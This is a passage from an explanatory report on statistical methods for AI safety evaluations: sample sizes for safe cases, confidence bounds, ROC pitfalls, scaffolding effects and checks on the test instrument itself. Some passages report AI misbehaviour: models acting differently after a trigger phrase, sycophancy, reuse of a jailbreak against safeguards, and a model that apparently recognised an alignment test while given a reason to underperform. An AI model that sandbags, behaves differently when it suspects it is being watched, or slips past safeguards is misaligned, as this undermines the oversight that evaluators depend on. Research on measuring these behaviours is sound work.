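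*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If the only verdicts are "useful" and "not useful", every model scores zero, which is a floor effect. A finer scale might show that some designs came closer to being useful than others.

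### Testing the best case before the methods

The highest score a test allows may be lower than its designer believes. Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, describes a simple check for this. SPRING-5 is a benchmark for methods that automatically repair the documentation AI agents read before using a software tool. For each of 20 tools, Huang wrote one description with a deliberate defect and one honest description. Huang also worked out the ideal number of calls, meaning the number an agent that makes no mistakes would need to make to the tool.

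The cost of a description is the number of calls that the agent makes with it, divided by the ideal number, so a perfect cost is 1. Each wrong answer counts as 25 calls. The score of a repair method is

gap closed = (cost with the defect − cost after the repair) / (cost with the defect − 1).

The honest description is the declared best case, so it should close nearly the whole gap. If it doesn't, something other than the documentation is limiting the agent's performance, and a method could score low because of a problem it couldn't fix.

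Huang ran this check on an earlier benchmark, SPRING-2, before using it to compare methods. Even with perfect documentation, the agent needed 343% of the ideal calls and completed only 51 of 60 tasks. This best case closed 37% of the gap, while one automatic method closed 58%, which would have given that method a score of 157% on a scale where the best case is 100%. The best case had already failed by a wide margin, even if luck in a noisy test might explain a method beating it. Huang excluded the dataset and ran no further comparison on it.

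SPRING-5 itself passed for all but one tool. In one run, the honest descriptions closed 98.4% of the gap. They repeatedly missed the ideal for only one tool, whose description mentions a confirming call that the agent doesn't need.

The range a test covers also depends on the model being tested. A stronger model nearly reached the ideal on four of the 20 tools even with the defective descriptions, while a weaker model had costs between 4.0 and 18.3 on the same four. Huang recommends naming such tools instead of including them in the average, because they leave no room for improvement and dilute the result from the others.

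The guard's makers could run a similar check by asking experts to apply the written policy to the 220 answers. If the experts matched the labels on 205 answers, the guard, which matched 208, would have beaten the declared best case. It may have learned quirks of the labels, or the labels may be wrong, and its makers should find out why before they advertise the score. Passing the check wouldn't make the test valid, because experts can also agree with the labels when every answer is too easy.

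### Performance at the threshold in use

Suppose the answers now range from blunt to subtle. The makers still have to choose a threshold, and a summary over all thresholds can hide how the guard performs at the one they choose. The usual summary starts with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, the evaluator moves the threshold across its full range and plots the guard's detection rate (the share of unsafe answers it blocks) against its false-refusal rate, usually called the false-alarm rate in this setting.

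The area under this curve equals the chance that the guard gives a random unsafe answer a higher suspicion score than a random safe one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two guards can have the same area for opposite reasons:

- Guard A gives 60% of the unsafe answers higher scores than any safe answer. It can't tell the other 40% from safe answers, so their scores are mixed at random with those of the safe ones.
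- Guard B gives 60% of the safe answers lower scores than any unsafe answer. It mixes the other 40% of safe answers at random with the unsafe ones.

For guard A, a random unsafe answer falls in the clearly separated group with probability 0.6. Otherwise, it ranks as more unsafe than a random safe answer half the time, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation for guard B's safe answers also gives 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of f, guard A detects a share 0.6 + 0.4f of the unsafe answers, and guard B detects a share f/0.4, up to 100%.

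| False-alarm rate | Guard A detects | Guard B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

Of 10,000 real answers, 100 are unsafe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each guard blocks 99 safe answers. Guard A also blocks about 60 of the unsafe ones, and guard B blocks two or three.

The area under the ROC curve can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates because it gives every false-alarm rate equal weight. Rates from 0 to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so two guards that performed equally everywhere else would differ by no more than 0.01, even if one detected everything in that range and the other detected nothing. A 40% false-alarm rate would be too high for most products, but it counts as much towards the area as the rates a product might use.

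Guard B could still be the better choice for screening answers before a slower, more accurate check. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, it stops every unsafe answer and lets 60% of the safe ones through, which leaves far fewer answers for the second check. The evaluator has to know how the guard will be used before choosing the false-alarm rate at which to compare the two.

Data alone can't determine where to set the threshold. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accepted a 10% false-alarm rate, which they call "a policy choice", for a method that looks for models behaving differently under test. At that rate, an auditor would needlessly re-examine about 17 of the 171 ordinary models used to set the threshold. Even at a fixed threshold, the detection rate depends on what the method has to detect. It caught 97% of runs in which a model became extra cautious only after a trigger phrase, but only 35% of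 those in which the model was extra cautious throughout.

The example guard's test set had 20 safe cases, too few to test the guard at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a single false alarm is already 5%.

### The same models under four conditions

Evaluators usually test a bare model, which receives a question and replies. Many products put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, has it review its own work or splits a task between several calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolding affects safety scores, with the main hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusal of harmful and harmless requests.

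Each model took the tests under four conditions. In the direct condition, it simply answered. In the ReAct condition, it could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent condition, another copy of the model criticised the first answer. In the map-reduce condition, one call split the question into parts, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the results.

With 2,617 questions, this gave 62,808 records. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because the wrong version of Gemini had answered, and analysed the remaining 60,112. The table gives each model's share of safe responses in the direct condition and the percentage-point change from that share in each of the other conditions.

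| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

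Gringras decided beforehand to treat an average change of less than 2 points as equivalent to none. ReAct and multi-agent met this standard, and map-reduce didn't (its 95% confidence interval was −8.1 to −6.4). But large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

The multi-agent average also hides opposite changes within the bias benchmark, BBQ. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't and "unknown" was correct. In a separate experiment, telling models to look hard for bias made them more likely to answer "unknown" even when the passage settled the question, which may explain the difference.

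Part of the map-reduce loss may come from a change in the test rather than in the models' safety. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model calls that answered the separate parts almost never saw the options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from two benchmarks, four models recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and Llama recovered none. A customer who uses map-reduce would still get the worse answers, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the scaffold had weakened the models' training.

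Answer format also mattered in a smaller comparison of five models on matched questions. The share of safe answers rose from 94.3% with multiple choice to 99.2% with open-ended questions on BBQ, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On BBQ, this created a ceiling effect that shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 6.7 points to 2.5. On sycophancy, the top model changed from GPT-5.2, which beat Opus 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice, to Opus, which beat GPT-5.2 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended questions. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring.

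Gringras acknowledges other weaknesses in the study. Opus helped build the testing software and was also one of the models tested. The map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded, but an independent team should repeat the study with software built using another model. The scaffolds were simple versions with their own prompts, and the benchmarks don't cover severe harms such as help with weapons. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be almost worthless or quite reliable.

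Some figures also changed a great deal between versions. Gringras's earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the BBQ format gap as 16.2 points, while the later paper gave it as 4.8. Both reported a map-reduce loss of 7.3 points, so that result seems more reliable than the exact size of the format effects.

### If no test can cover every condition

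An evaluator may be unable to test the whole range in which the decision is made, because users write in hundreds of languages, products change every month, and each new scaffold multiplies the number of combinations. That is a reason to limit the claim to the range tested. Results outside that range can't be estimated without further evidence or an argument that the tested results extend to it.

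Results from tested cases are easiest to extend to untested ones when the cases differ in difficulty. If a guard blocks nearly all the subtle bomb instructions, it will probably block the blunt ones too, so an evaluator with a small budget should favour harder cases. This works only if difficulty is the main difference between the cases, so blocking subtle bomb instructions is weak evidence that the guard will block instructions for fraud.

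Results are harder to extend across conditions, because no scaffold Gringras tested was worst for every model. An evaluator who tested only map-reduce, expecting it to be the most demanding condition, would have overestimated Llama's resistance to sycophancy in the other three. It is safest to test the configuration that the company will sell. Shorter adaptive tests could make it practical to test several configurations, though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that each new setting needs its own calibration.

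A properly limited claim about the guard might be that it blocked 190 of 200 prepared unsafe answers in English when it received each answer whole, at a threshold where it also blocked 2 of 20 safe answers. If the product later sends the guard one paragraph at a time, a recipe spread over several paragraphs may look harmless in every part. The 5% miss rate would no longer apply, and the makers would have to measure it again.

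## How many safe cases does a safety test need?

Safety tests often contain many unsafe cases and few safe ones, because their designers set out to find harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares eight test suites. The two most widely cited, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of 520 and 400 harmful requests. A separate suite, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts to check whether models refuse too much. A developer who runs only AdvBench therefore learns nothing about false refusals. Some tests are more balanced, such as R-Judge, in which nearly half the records are safe.

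Only 20 of the 220 cases in the guard's test are safe answers, and only safe answers can reveal a false refusal. If the guard's makers added 2,000 unsafe answers, the test would look ten times as thorough but would be no better at detecting false refusals.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the guard had released all 20 safe answers. If it blocks safe answers at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of no false refusals in n cases is (1 − p)^n. A guard that blocks 10% of safe answers would therefore release all 20 about 12% of the time, so this result wouldn't rule out a false-refusal rate of 10%.

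The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Safe cases, with no false refusals | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
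| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A perfect result on 20 safe answers therefore can't support a claim that the guard blocks fewer than 5% of all safe answers. The makers would need to test at least 59 safe answers and find that the guard blocked none of them.

In practice, 59 safe answers are too few even for a good guard. A guard with a true false-refusal rate of 2%, well inside the limit, has only a 30% chance of letting all 59 through. The makers need a larger test that allows some errors.

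### When there are some errors

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any number of errors. After k errors in n cases, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. When k is 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean result. For the guard's actual 2 false refusals in 20, it gives the 28% bound from the beginning of this report. The next table shows how many safe cases would support a 5% limit, calculated with the same formula.

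| False refusals allowed | Safe cases needed | Chance that a guard with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

The makers have to choose a row before the test. If they start with 59 cases and keep adding cases until the result falls within the limit, they give a bad guard several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

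Many papers report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and so has a higher upper limit. With no errors in 20 cases, that limit is 16.8% instead of 13.9%. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, gives two-sided intervals for its safety failures. Human raters found 13 failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. One model had 3 failures in 90, almost the same rate, but its interval was wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%. When no failures occur, the lower limit is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation for rare failures, since showing that their rate is above zero can take an enormous sample.

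### What 20 out of 20 supports

In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested an AI tutor that must not reveal an answer until someone with authority permits it. A gate checks each request for permission. Kadir gave it 100 requests in five groups of 20. The gate correctly granted all 60 requests in the three groups where students had permission to see the answer, a similar example or a different notation. It also correctly refused all 40 requests in the two groups where the student only claimed to have permission or had permission for a different problem.

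Each score of 20 out of 20 supports an error rate below 13.9% for that kind of request. Pooling the 60 requests that the gate should have granted lowers the bound to 4.9%, but that bound applies to the average over three kinds of request, and one kind could be considerably worse than the others.

The formula may also not fit this test. If the gate is ordinary code that looks up a permission record, 20 requests of the same kind all run the same rule, so one success makes the other 19 nearly certain. Kadir would learn very little from another 20 requests of that kind, while a new kind of request might expose a bug. Kadir's claim is suitably narrow. It covers the gate's behaviour when the permission records are genuine and users can't alter them, but not the quality of the tutor's explanations.

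Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, obtained the same result with a method for finding faults in a simulated system. The method raised no false alarms on 20 healthy components. They reported the upper bound of 13.9% and accepted it because they had set a limit of 20% in advance. They would have had to reject it under a 5% limit. Their simulation ran 3,456,000 episodes, but they calculated the bound from the 20 components because episodes that involve the same component are not independent.

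### Why near-copies don't count as new cases

The guard's makers could turn their 20 safe answers into 200 by rewriting each one ten times. If the guard blocks an answer about cleaning products, it will probably block most of the rewrites too, so the makers would learn much less than from 200 unrelated answers. Kaur gives the standard correction:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same case. With m = 10, the 200 answers are worth about 105 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, about 36 if ρ is 0.5, and only the original 20 if ρ is 1.

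This correction is rough, and Kaur warns against using the effective number in the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A simpler and more cautious method is to count each original case once, as a failure if any of its versions fails. Kadir did something similar for three versions of the tutor that wrote their replies by fixed rules. None leaked an answer on 599 prompts, according to the majority of three judge models. The prompts came from 394 different problems, so Kadir reported an upper bound of 0.76%, where 599 independent prompts would have given 0.50%. Both figures cover only leaks that the judges flag. In a later, exploratory comparison, the judges' majority caught only about a tenth of the leaks that most of the human raters saw.

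Treating repeated cases as independent can greatly exaggerate precision. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, gave 350 prompts to several models under several conditions and collected 8,830 responses. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set provided only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects still pointed in the same direction after a correction.

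In other studies, the correction changed little. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which looks for cultural blind spots in tests of image generators, derived 10,709 prompts from 1,452 harms. Its main effect was 0.82 when each prompt counted separately and 0.80 when prompts about the same harm counted as one. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how the wording of a judge model's instructions affects its verdicts, also reached the same conclusions with and without a correction for items that shared a source. Both studies had strong effects and large samples, so their conclusions could survive a correction that might overturn those of a test with 20 safe cases.

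Failures can also be concentrated in a few cases. In another of Kadir's experiments, 12 kinds of attack on 40 problems gave 480 conversations, and 8 of them (1.7%) ended in a leak. Six of the leaks involved one problem, so the leaks affected at most three of the 40 problems. A school that used the worst problem would see a leak rate far above 1.7%.

Cases used to tune the guard are not independent evidence either. Kadir revised a rule-based checker until it caught all 100 leaks in a practice set. The formula would give a miss rate below 3%. The checker caught none of the leaks in a fresh set of cases, where the leaks were encoded.

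### When unsafe answers are rare

When 1% of real traffic was unsafe, most of the answers the guard blocked were safe. That share rises as unsafe answers become rarer. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 real answers are unsafe and the guard blocks 95 of them. The table shows how many safe answers it would also block at three false-refusal rates, and how many safe cases the makers would need to test to support each rate as an upper limit if the guard blocked none of them.

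| False-refusal rate | Safe answers blocked | Share of blocked answers that are unsafe | Safe cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% | 2,995 |

Even at a false-refusal rate of 0.1%, about half of the blocked answers would be false alarms. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 150 times as many safe cases as the makers have.

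Rarity causes a similar problem for tests that use unsafe prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts can support an upper limit of 0.57% on a model's rate of harmful answers. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% still has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on the test. At a rate of one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

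### Comparing two versions takes even more cases

The makers will eventually want to replace the guard with a new version. If they compare the two versions on only 20 safe answers, one lucky result can hide a real decline.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, simulated this decision for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The current version's true pass rate was 80% to 90%, depending on the type of case, and the new version's was 5 points lower for every type. A simple rule released the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the current version's. The researchers' gate estimated the probability that the new version was more than 3 points worse. If that probability was at least 40%, the gate withheld the new version for human review or blocked it. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each test size, then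 repeated them with a new version exactly as good as the current one.

| Cases per version | Simple rule releases the worse version | Gate releases the worse version | Gate withholds an equally good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% |

With 20 cases, the gate released the worse version less often than the simple rule did, but still a third of the time, and it withheld an equally good version about half the time. With a less cautious setting, it released the worse version about as often as the simple rule did. Adding cases reduced errors slowly, partly because the 3-point tolerance leaves only 2 points of the 5-point decline to detect. In this simulation, the simple rule would need about 1,800 cases per version to release the worse one only 5% of the time.

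These simulations treat the two versions' results as independent. Testing both versions on the same cases usually removes much of the noise, because only the cases on which they disagree can separate them. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this to calculate how many cases it takes to show that two models are practically equal. Developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and often announce that the loss of accuracy is negligible. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this, since a small enough test would hardly ever find one. The developer has to state a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and then needs about

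n = 6.18 × d / m²

cases, where d is the share of cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. This gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equality within the margin if the models really are equal, and any true difference raises the number. On MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, d was typically 0.14, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,160 questions and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many.

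Singh then audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and five reported too little for anyone to calculate whether their tests were large enough. When Singh applied a margin of 2 points to the other 11, ten of the tests were large enough, and the last had 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010. It would also have been large enough if Singh had assumed a slightly lower value for d. The audit is therefore weak evidence that such tests are too small, but much better evidence that readers can't check the claims, because none of the 16 sources released the individual results for the tasks in question. Those results matter because a compressed model can get some questions newly wrong and others newly right, and these changes can cancel out in its overall accuracy. Among 1,707 comparisons in public records, Singh found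 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of these it got different questions right.

If two versions of the guard disagree on 5% of safe answers, the makers would need about 770 safe answers to show that the versions' false-refusal rates are within 2 percentage points of each other.

### Too few models

When a claim is about models in general, the sample is the set of models tested. Wang and colleagues, whose audit showed that always answering "unsafe" beats several real models on R-Judge, also tested whether safety benchmarks rank models in the same order. They compared the share of safe records that each model recognised on R-Judge with its score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the rank correlation was +0.02, or almost none. Across the first seven, it had been −0.64, which suggested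 that models better at recognising safe behaviour were also more willing to do harm.

Seven models are too few to support such a claim. A rank correlation based on seven models must be at least 0.79, positive or negative, to be significant at the usual 5% level. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The +0.02 is also unstable. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39, because models from the same developer resemble each other, much as rewrites of one prompt do.

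Checking for statistical significance would not have been enough to prevent a misleading result. Across the first nine models, the share of safe records recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores, which is statistically significant for a sample of nine. Across 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. The first models in a study are rarely a random sample, and running more test cases on each model doesn't change that.

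### If safe cases are expensive

Good safe cases take work, because someone has to write or find answers that a guard might block and get people to agree that they are harmless. A small team may reasonably object that it can't produce 300.

A small test is still worth running because it can reveal a serious fault. If the guard blocks 30% of safe answers, a test of 20 safe answers will almost certainly include at least one false refusal. If it blocked 5 of the 20, its makers could be 95% confident that the true rate was above 10%, and they could reject it without collecting more cases. However, 20 safe answers are too few to show that a guard meets a 5% limit, even if it blocks none of them.

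A single failure that others can reproduce also proves that the system can fail in that way, and no number of clean results can rule out such a failure. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts with the hypothesis that the rate is 0.05%. In a test of 520 prompts, one harmful answer favours the higher rate by only about 1.5 to 1, and a clean result favours the lower rate by about 1.3 to 1. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower one by about 14 to 1. One harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five.

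The makers may also be able to get safe cases with little work from real traffic, where almost every answer is safe. An answer that the guard releases can't be a false refusal, so people only need to read the ones it blocks. If 1% of answers are unsafe and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones, it will block about 58 out of 3,000 real answers. Reading those 58 gives an estimate based on nearly 3,000 safe cases, as long as few of the answers come from the same conversation or template. Most of these cases will be easy, such as recipes and holiday plans. The makers will still have to collect borderline cases by hand, such as the warning about cleaning products, and should report the two groups separately.

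## Why should the instrument be checked before the claim?

Ambiguous labels, a baseline that releases nothing, a narrow range and a shortage of safe cases can all let a useless guard pass a test about as easily as a good one. A pass then tells us nothing about which kind of guard we have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a pass is worth:

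odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good guard) / P(pass | useless guard).

Suppose a customer thinks a guard is equally likely to be good or useless, and 95% of good guards pass the test. If 95% of useless guards also pass, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, and a pass leaves the probability that the guard is good at 50%. If only 10% of useless guards pass, the ratio is 9.5, and a pass raises that probability to about 90%.

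| Useless guards that pass | Probability of a good guard after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

It is easy to build a test that useless guards pass. If the pass mark were 90% accuracy, for example, a program that blocks everything would pass the test with 220 cases.

Often nobody knows what share of useless guards would pass the test. If the customer thinks pass rates of 95% and 10% are equally likely, a useless guard passes 52.5% of the time on average, and a pass raises the probability that a guard is good to only 64%. Evaluators can estimate the pass rate by testing guards they have deliberately broken. If 2 out of 20 pass, the estimate is 10%, with an upper confidence bound of 28%. Even at that upper bound, a pass would raise the probability that a guard is good to 77%.

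### Why the order matters

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the evaluator checks the instrument before or after the test, but the order matters in practice because people who already know the result tend to look for faults only when they dislike it. The guard's makers announce the result if it passes, but if it fails, they inspect the labels, nearly always find something wrong, and run the test again.

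Each correction may be justified, but it also gives a useless guard another chance to pass. If that guard has an independent 10% chance of passing each attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 19% in two attempts and 41% in five. A pass within five attempts therefore raises the probability that the guard is good to only about 71%, compared with 90% for a pass on a single attempt.

The overlooked error can also make a system fail a test it should have passed. Childs (2026), an essay about an automated research system, describes a program that graded whether what the system learned in one domain helped it in another. The program's scores showed no such transfer, and Childs believed this for about two weeks and began replanning the research. Childs then noticed that the score for a given target was 1.64 whether the source was related, unrelated or randomly shuffled, so it couldn't be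 measuring transfer. After the program was corrected, measured transfer between two air pollutants that follow the same physical law was about 98% of the achievable maximum.

Childs argues that evaluators look hard for inflated scores but rarely for missed abilities. Childs acknowledges that the evidence comes mostly from one person's own system, but the point matters for safety. If a broken scorer returns zero on a test for a dangerous ability, everyone gets the reassuring result they hoped for and has little reason to investigate.

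### The claim determines what to check

An evaluator has to write down the claim before deciding whether a test is good enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches three kinds of claim to the set-up each needs.

| Claim | Appropriate set-up |
|---|---|
| The system can do a certain task | The strongest credible combination of tools, software and budget |
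| System A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared software or a fixed set of standard options |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question |

The wrong test set-up can make a system look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI cites a cyber skills test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower limit on what the system could do. The institute's experts also attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards with custom software that reused one successful jailbreak across many requests. A test with simple prompts would have missed this.

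The guard's 220 prepared answers are a poor test of the claim that it can stop a determined attacker, who would keep rephrasing a request until something got through.

OpenAI develops the models that outside evaluators test, so it has a stake in how they are tested. Its guidance also leaves open how to test claims about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Such claims are hard to test partly because a model may recognise the test. When Apollo, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The correct answers are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

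### An instrument gate, step by step

An instrument gate is a set of checks that an evaluation must pass before anyone uses its result for or against a claim. For a guard, six checks cover the faults described so far:

1. **The scorer receives what it should score.** The evaluator reads a sample of the exact text that reached the scorer, and plants a few items with obvious marks, such as an empty answer and a blatant bomb recipe.
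2. **Raters agree on the labels.** At least two people label the cases independently, and the evaluator calculates their agreement beyond chance.
3. **Constant policies score badly and the baseline has headroom.** The evaluator works out the scores for blocking everything and releasing everything, and confirms that enough harmful answers get through without the guard.
4. **The range covers the decision.** The cases include answers as subtle as those that matter in use, and the guard runs at the threshold and in the configuration that customers will get.
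5. **There are enough safe cases.** The evaluator calculates whether the best possible result would support the claimed limit on false refusals.
6. **Repeated runs agree.** The evaluator runs the same cases twice and compares the verdicts.

Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a product is released. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. But high agreement doesn't make a test valid if its tasks are faulty. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. It therefore makes sense to score constant policies, such as always doing nothing, before paying raters, because this costs very little.

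Once the instrument passes, the evaluator writes down the claim, the limit, the metric, the treatment of ambiguous cases and the results that would count as a pass or a fail. These criteria are then final, and the evaluator tests the claim on cases that nobody used to tune the guard or the test.

*ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) applies a similar rule to researchers who develop a model on a substitute for data they can't access. The researchers fix every requirement before opening the real data, and a good result on one can't compensate for a missing result on another.

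### The guard goes through the gate

The guard's makers want to claim that, on answers like those in their test, the guard misses at most 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly blocks at most 5% of safe ones. The table gives invented but plausible findings for each check.

| Check | What the makers find | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's input | In 20 sampled cases, the guard received the full answer and the log recorded its actual decision | Yes |
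| Labels | Two raters agree on 215 of 220 cases, with an alpha of 0.87 | Yes |
| Constant policies and headroom | Both constant policies have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and all 200 unsafe answers get through without the guard | Yes |
| Range | The unsafe answers range from blunt to subtle, and the guard runs at the product's threshold | Yes |
| Safe cases | Even no false refusals in 20 cases would give an upper bound of 13.9% | No |
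| Repeats | The guard changes 2 of 220 verdicts on a second run | Yes |

The makers can count safe cases without running the guard, and they can compare two runs without looking at the labels. They can therefore complete both checks without learning the score.

They can then test the claim about misses. The guard misses 10 of 200 unsafe answers, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 8%, so the claim passes.

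The verdict on false refusals is "not estimable". The guard wrongly blocked 2 of the 20 safe answers. Separate 95% bounds put the true rate as low as about 2% or as high as about 28%, so it could be well below the 5% limit or far above it. The makers could have predicted before the test that 20 safe cases were too few for the claim to pass, although four or more false refusals would have shown that the rate was above 5%. They need more safe cases to give the claim a fair chance of passing. With 234, for example, it could pass with up to six false refusals.

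### Separate verdicts for separate claims

A single verdict would hide this difference. An overall "pass" would imply that the guard rarely blocks safe answers, and an overall "fail" would discard good evidence about misses. Zhu and Chang, whose fault-finding method raised no false alarms on 20 healthy components, use a "claim ledger" instead. It has a separate line for each question and states which conclusion readers should not draw. They record whether the test ran as planned, whether it met its safety limit and which parts of the system it covered, and they mark each hypothesis as pass, fail or not estimable. A ledger for the guard might look like this:

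| Question | Verdict | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test run as planned? | Yes | The guard works |
| Does the guard miss at most 10% of unsafe answers like these? | Pass | It would stop a determined attacker |
| Does it wrongly block at most 5% of safe answers like these? | Not estimable | It meets the limit, or it doesn't |

The third verdict mattered in Zhu and Chang's own simulation. They divided a decision-making system into 24 components and ran it under three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations. The system rarely used some components, so a fault in them would have left little evidence. Zhu and Chang refused to score 17 combinations because there was too little fault-free data, and another because they couldn't compare the data before and after. If they had recorded these 18 as "no fault found", a quarter of their results would have described components they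 had hardly observed.

"Not estimable" is a common verdict even for good systems. In one of Mahato and Dhungana's simulations, the process for generating substitute data was adequate 95% of the time, which met their requirement. With a moderate amount of evidence, one of their methods validated it in only 5.6% of runs, and another in 64.2%. They call undecided cases "unresolved" and emphasise that a failure to validate is not evidence of a violation.

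A verdict on an instrument may also stop holding when conditions change. Zhu and Chang ran a detector that raises an alarm when new data differ from a stored reference. It raised 29 alarms on 45 batches of data without faults. The reference came from the middle level of demand, where 15 batches raised no alarms. All 29 alarms came from the other two levels, where the data had changed, so it would be a mistake to read them as a 64% false-alarm rate. Similarly, if the guard's users switch from recipes to chemistry homework, its makers should repeat the gate before relying on the old result.

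### Planted effects and null simulations

A gate can be wrong, so evaluators need to calibrate it on cases with known answers. They can plant an effect and check whether the instrument detects it. They can also run a null simulation, in which there is no effect, and count how often the instrument reports one.

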